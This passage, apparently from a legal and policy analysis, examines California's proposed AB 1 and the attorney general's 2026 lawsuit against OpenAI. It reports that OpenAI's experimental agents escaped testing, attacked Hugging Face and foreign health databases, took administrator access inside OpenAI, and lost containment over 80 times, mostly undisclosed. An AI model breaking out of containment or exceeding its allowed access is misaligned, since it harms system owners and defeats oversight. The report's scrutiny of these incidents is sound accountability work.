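Newsom's administration recommended such a law on November 18. Its report, prepared with advice from four outside experts, calls for wider incident reporting, state safety standards, and independent checks from training through release. It would also let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which contained some of these ideas,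 and he still says the veto was right at the time.

On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, or AB 1. According to her summary, *ASSURE Act* (2026), the bill would make the previous summer's loss-of-control incidents reportable. Developers would have 24 hours to report instead of 15 days, and one hour to warn an authority if lives were in imminent danger. The bill would also lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one (Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026)).

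AB 1 would also give the state a way to notice missing reports. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers, much as bank examiners work inside banks. OpenAI, which chose what METR and Redwood could examine, would not choose these evaluators. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a developer disclose information about one, and whistleblowers would get stronger protection. The HSBC and TD Bank cases suggest that permanent inspectors do not catch everything, but the evaluators would raise the chance of discovering a missing report more than a bigger fine would.

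The bill would cover more companies than SB 53. According to Mowshowitz (2026), whose commentary *RTFB* strongly supports the bill, it would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure. Its strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research, instead of those with more than $500 million in revenue. A well-funded newcomer with few sales could then face the same rules as OpenAI, which gives Kimura's argument about competition more weight. Mowshowitz answers that the restrictions would hold back the leading companies, since they have the most advanced models to restrict. How far this is true depends on how closely rivals follow them, and on whether a company that spends $100 million can afford a permanent evaluator as easily as one that spends billions.

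Bonta, who would have to enforce SB 53, is formally sponsoring AB 1 with his department to widen the law. Their support for a wider law may mean that his office has found SB 53 hard to use. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly welcomed the bill, though they were not speaking for their companies. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also supports amending it.

AB 1 is one of 21 AI measures that lawmakers introduced on the first day of the new session, and it cannot move forward until January 2027. Newsom has said he will order agencies to begin preparing for bills based on his administration's report, but he is in his final weeks as governor, so his successor will decide whether to sign AB 1. Congress could also act first. The draft federal bill would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and could conflict with some of California's proposals, according to Newsweek's *California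 Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), although nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

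## States investigate and sue OpenAI, 2026

While California's legislators debated widening SB 53, attorneys general were pursuing OpenAI under older, more general laws. In August 2026, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to the company about the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had carried out during a test in July. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the coalition blamed the attack on inadequate safeguards and oversight, and alleged breaches of consumer protection and data privacy law. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which, unlike a letter, a company can't lawfully ignore.

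California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, opened a formal investigation in September. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He served a subpoena on September 30. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), says it was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry obeyed California law. Bonta moved quickly for an office that had announced its AI unit only in February, suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, less than four months after the company had identified its own models as the attackers.

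Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to people who use ChatGPT. Florida sued first, on June 1. Its complaint names Sam Altman personally and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Eight more states sued in October. These cases do not concern incident reports, but they are evidence that officials in both parties are willing to act against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and Bonta is a Democrat. The Republican officials who wrote to OpenAI in August were also pressing the company when a Republican president was about to sign a voluntary accord with it.

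### What California alleges

The defendants in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The complaint also lists "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add people or companies later. It does not name Altman or any other executive.

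The state relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A statement breaks this law if it is likely to deceive the public, and the attorney general does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to mislead anyone or that a particular customer lost money. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the more specific allegation that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework calls for.

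The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets governments stop conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. Older cases typically involved blocked roads and polluted streams. California argues that everyone who depends on an internet-connected computer now has to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. The complaint mentions the danger to power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

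This claim has a mixed record in California. Cities and counties used it successfully against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous, but in 2021 an Orange County judge rejected a similar claim against four opioid manufacturers. California's case against OpenAI is stronger than either in that the company's own agents broke into other people's computers, whereas paint and pills passed through many hands before they hurt anyone. But it is weaker in that the known victims are few and have suffered modest harm, so the state has to rely mostly on possible future harm to show that a large part of the public is affected.

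The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Under SB 53, a developer's reporting deadline is postponed while it is unaware of an incident, but in this lawsuit the state treats the failure to notice as part of the offense.

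The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI deliberately removed some safeguards from its experimental models. Developers have a legitimate reason to do this, because they can't test how well a model can hack if its protections make it refuse. But a company that removes those protections has more reason to secure the environment around the model, and the state alleges that OpenAI knew this environment was flawed.

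### Eighty losses of control

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The public therefore did not know about at least 53 of them, even though journalists, outside investigators and several governments had spent the summer asking OpenAI about such incidents.

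The complaint describes a few kinds of incident, including attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign government databases that hold health information. In another, a swarm of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The public does not know how serious the rest were. "Lost control" could cover anything from an agent that briefly reached a website to one that broke into a company, so the number of incidents alone is a poor measure of how much danger people were in.

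The state says OpenAI refused to give it a full account and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The complaint doesn't allege the crime of obstruction, though, and the figure of 80 came from OpenAI. A court will have to decide whether the company was hiding incidents or disputing the scope of a broad demand, as large companies routinely do.

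A lawsuit gives the state better tools for gathering evidence. Each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Bonta's lawyers will be able to ask when OpenAI first understood that its agents were escaping, a question the company kept METR and Redwood Research from examining.

### Why the case does not rest on SB 53

SB 53 was written for dangerous failures at companies like OpenAI, but the complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. The simplest explanation is that SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of these incidents, since nobody is known to have been hurt. If Bonta had sued over a missing report, OpenAI's lawyers could have called the Cal OES official who said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold to testify.

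He can argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading without proving an increased risk of catastrophe, which the deception clause would have required.

SB 53 also penalizes a large developer that does not follow its published safety framework, and the missing monitoring could be such a violation. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. Bonta is also asking for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law.

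This choice means a smaller fine for each violation. If SB 53 had covered all 80 losses of control and OpenAI had reported none of them, the maximum fine would have been $80 million. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the maximum is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. SB 53's maximum fine per violation is 400 times larger, but the state may never be able to impose it.

### OpenAI's reply

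OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry. As Barmann quotes him, Pusateri did not dispute the figure of 80.

Pusateri has a point about the industry, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models also entered other organizations' systems. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law, in a complaint dated four days before Bonta's. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several developers were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cases in which models had acted without human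 direction. Public Citizen, one of the four groups, also compiles the lists of dropped federal cases.

The point is a weak legal defense, however, because Bonta's case depends on what OpenAI itself promised, knew and withheld rather than on what other companies did. OpenAI was also responsible for the most serious known attack. If the attorney general never investigates similar incidents at other companies, Pusateri's complaint will look more justified.

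Private groups can ask for an injunction, but unlike the attorney general, they cannot collect civil penalties and must show that they themselves lost money or property because of the conduct. OpenAI and the other defendants will probably dispute that they meet this requirement before a court considers the incidents.

### What the penalty could be

Suppose a court finds that each of the 80 losses of control was one violation by each of the two defendants. The maximum penalty is then

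80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns that amount in about ten minutes. The amount is also less than half of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

The law does not define a violation, so the total depends on what the court decides to count. The most important recent precedent is *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, which a California appeals court decided in 2022. Johnson & Johnson sold pelvic mesh, an implant for women, with instructions and marketing that left out or played down serious risks. The trial judge counted each time deceptive material reached its audience, such as when a set of instructions or a brochure went out, rather than each misleading sentence or each injured patient.

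This produced about 153,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and another 122,000 of a companion law against false advertising. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 each, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million. The appeals court accepted this way of counting because the right method depends on the circumstances of each case. It removed about $42 million for sales conversations, lunches and health fairs, where the state had no evidence of what the company's representatives had said. The remaining $302 million was about 0.3% of the company's 2021 revenue. Johnson & Johnson objected that the law had not given it fair notice of how a court would count violations, but the US Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in 2023.

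The table applies both ways of counting to OpenAI's two defendants. The numbers of people reached are hypothetical.

| What counts as a violation | Number | At the $2,500 maximum | At the rate in *Johnson & Johnson* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Each Californian whom a misleading statement reached | 100,000 | $500 million | $250 million |
| Each Californian whom a misleading statement reached | 1 million | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

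Counting statements instead of incidents makes the penalty more than a thousand times larger, even if only 100,000 people saw a statement. The state has better evidence than it had for the sales lunches because OpenAI's assurances are in writing, but it will have difficulty proving who saw them. Johnson & Johnson sent its instructions to doctors who were deciding whether to use an implant, whereas most ChatGPT users have probably never opened a technical document like a safety framework. A judge may doubt that many of them chose the product because of how OpenAI tested unreleased models.

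A judge could also decline to penalize the Foundation separately for the company's statements, which would halve every figure in the table. A constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits the total. But the Unfair Competition Law requires the judge to consider the defendant's assets when setting the penalty, so a company's size is a reason to fine it more.

The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the violations. In principle, surrendering profits is the remedy closest to Becker's condition, since it removes the gain. But the gain is hard to measure here, because OpenAI as a whole was losing money in 2025 and the benefit of a poorly monitored test is mostly time saved in developing a later model.

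A penalty based on public statements also gives developers an incentive the state may not want, to promise less about safety so that a court has fewer misleading statements to count. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which only partly limits this incentive.

### The 2025 agreement

California also has a power over OpenAI that it lacks over Google, Meta or Anthropic. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and the state's attorney general supervises charities and can go to court to protect their assets. When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. In October 2025 Bonta agreed not to oppose the plan, and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding in return.

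The Foundation kept control of the business and received a stake of about 26%. Its Safety and Security Committee reviews models and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also promised to stay in California.

If OpenAI broke these commitments, Bonta could try to enforce the agreement in court or use his powers over charities, even without an incident that met SB 53's definition. He could ask, for example, whether the committee knew about the 80 losses of control and what it did about them. But the power to halt a release does not clearly extend to tests of unreleased models, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on one.

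The November complaint names the Foundation but does not cite charity law in its caption. Advocates had wanted Bonta to use this power before the attack. In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him to revisit the agreement. Economic Security Project quoted one of its members, Teri Olle, calling the unresolved questions a "potential liability" for OpenAI's investors, with a stock market listing approaching. A company preparing to sell shares to the public must disclose serious lawsuits to buyers, so a listing would give OpenAI a reason to settle.

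The agreement also gives Bonta reasons for restraint. He approved the restructuring, so accusing OpenAI of breaking the agreement would mean admitting that his own safeguards had failed. A large penalty would also reduce the value of the Foundation's stake, a charitable asset that his office is supposed to protect. The Foundation holds 26% of the company, so a $500 million corporate penalty would indirectly cost it about $130 million, in addition to anything it had to pay itself. Similar collateral consequences made federal prosecutors hesitate to charge banks, though a penalty of this size would threaten neither OpenAI nor the economy.

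### How the case might end

The lawsuit had barely begun by early December 2026. Bonta defended it in his November 22 newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No settlement or ruling appears to have been announced. Defendants in California courts normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal response was not due until at least mid-December.

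Most suits of this kind settle, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. In 2023 Google paid California $93 million to settle claims that it had misled people about tracking their location. That was about three hours of revenue for its parent company, Alphabet. Google also promised clearer disclosures and internal reviews of some changes to its privacy practices. States that go to trial can win much more. In 2019, 41 states and the District of Columbia settled with Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh for about $117 million, a little over a third of what California alone won at trial.

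But trials are slow. The pelvic mesh case took almost seven years, from the complaint in 2016 to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear it in 2023. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement, after a trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion. OpenAI will have replaced the models in this case several times before a case as long as either of these could finish.

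The state can get a faster result by asking for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial. If a government enforcing a law shows that it will probably win, California judges presume that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. But if the defendant shows that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, the judge has to weigh that harm against the danger to the public. OpenAI could argue that it would lose its position in the industry if it had to halt testing, and a larger business could claim a larger harm. OpenAI would find it much harder to resist an order that only required better isolation and monitoring.

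OpenAI says it has already made some of these changes. In August it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It paused training of its most capable models in September, but the pause ended on October 1, the day after Bonta served his subpoena. A settlement that only repeated such promises would require little more of OpenAI, though making them part of a court judgment would have some value. Anyone who intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law can owe up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If the judgment required OpenAI to report every loss of control, hiding one for a year could cost it about $2.2 million, more than twice SB 53's maximum for a missed report.

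A settlement would do more to enforce reporting if it set a deadline that ran from the incident, or from when a competent company would have noticed it, and required OpenAI to keep its logs. The state, not OpenAI, would need to choose an outside monitor who could read those logs and ask what managers knew. The settlement could require a named executive to certify that the list of incidents was complete, as Mark Zuckerberg must certify Facebook's privacy program. OpenAI should also have to give the state the full record of the 80 incidents and publish as much of it as security allows, because if the other 53 stayed secret, the public would learn less than it would have from a trial.
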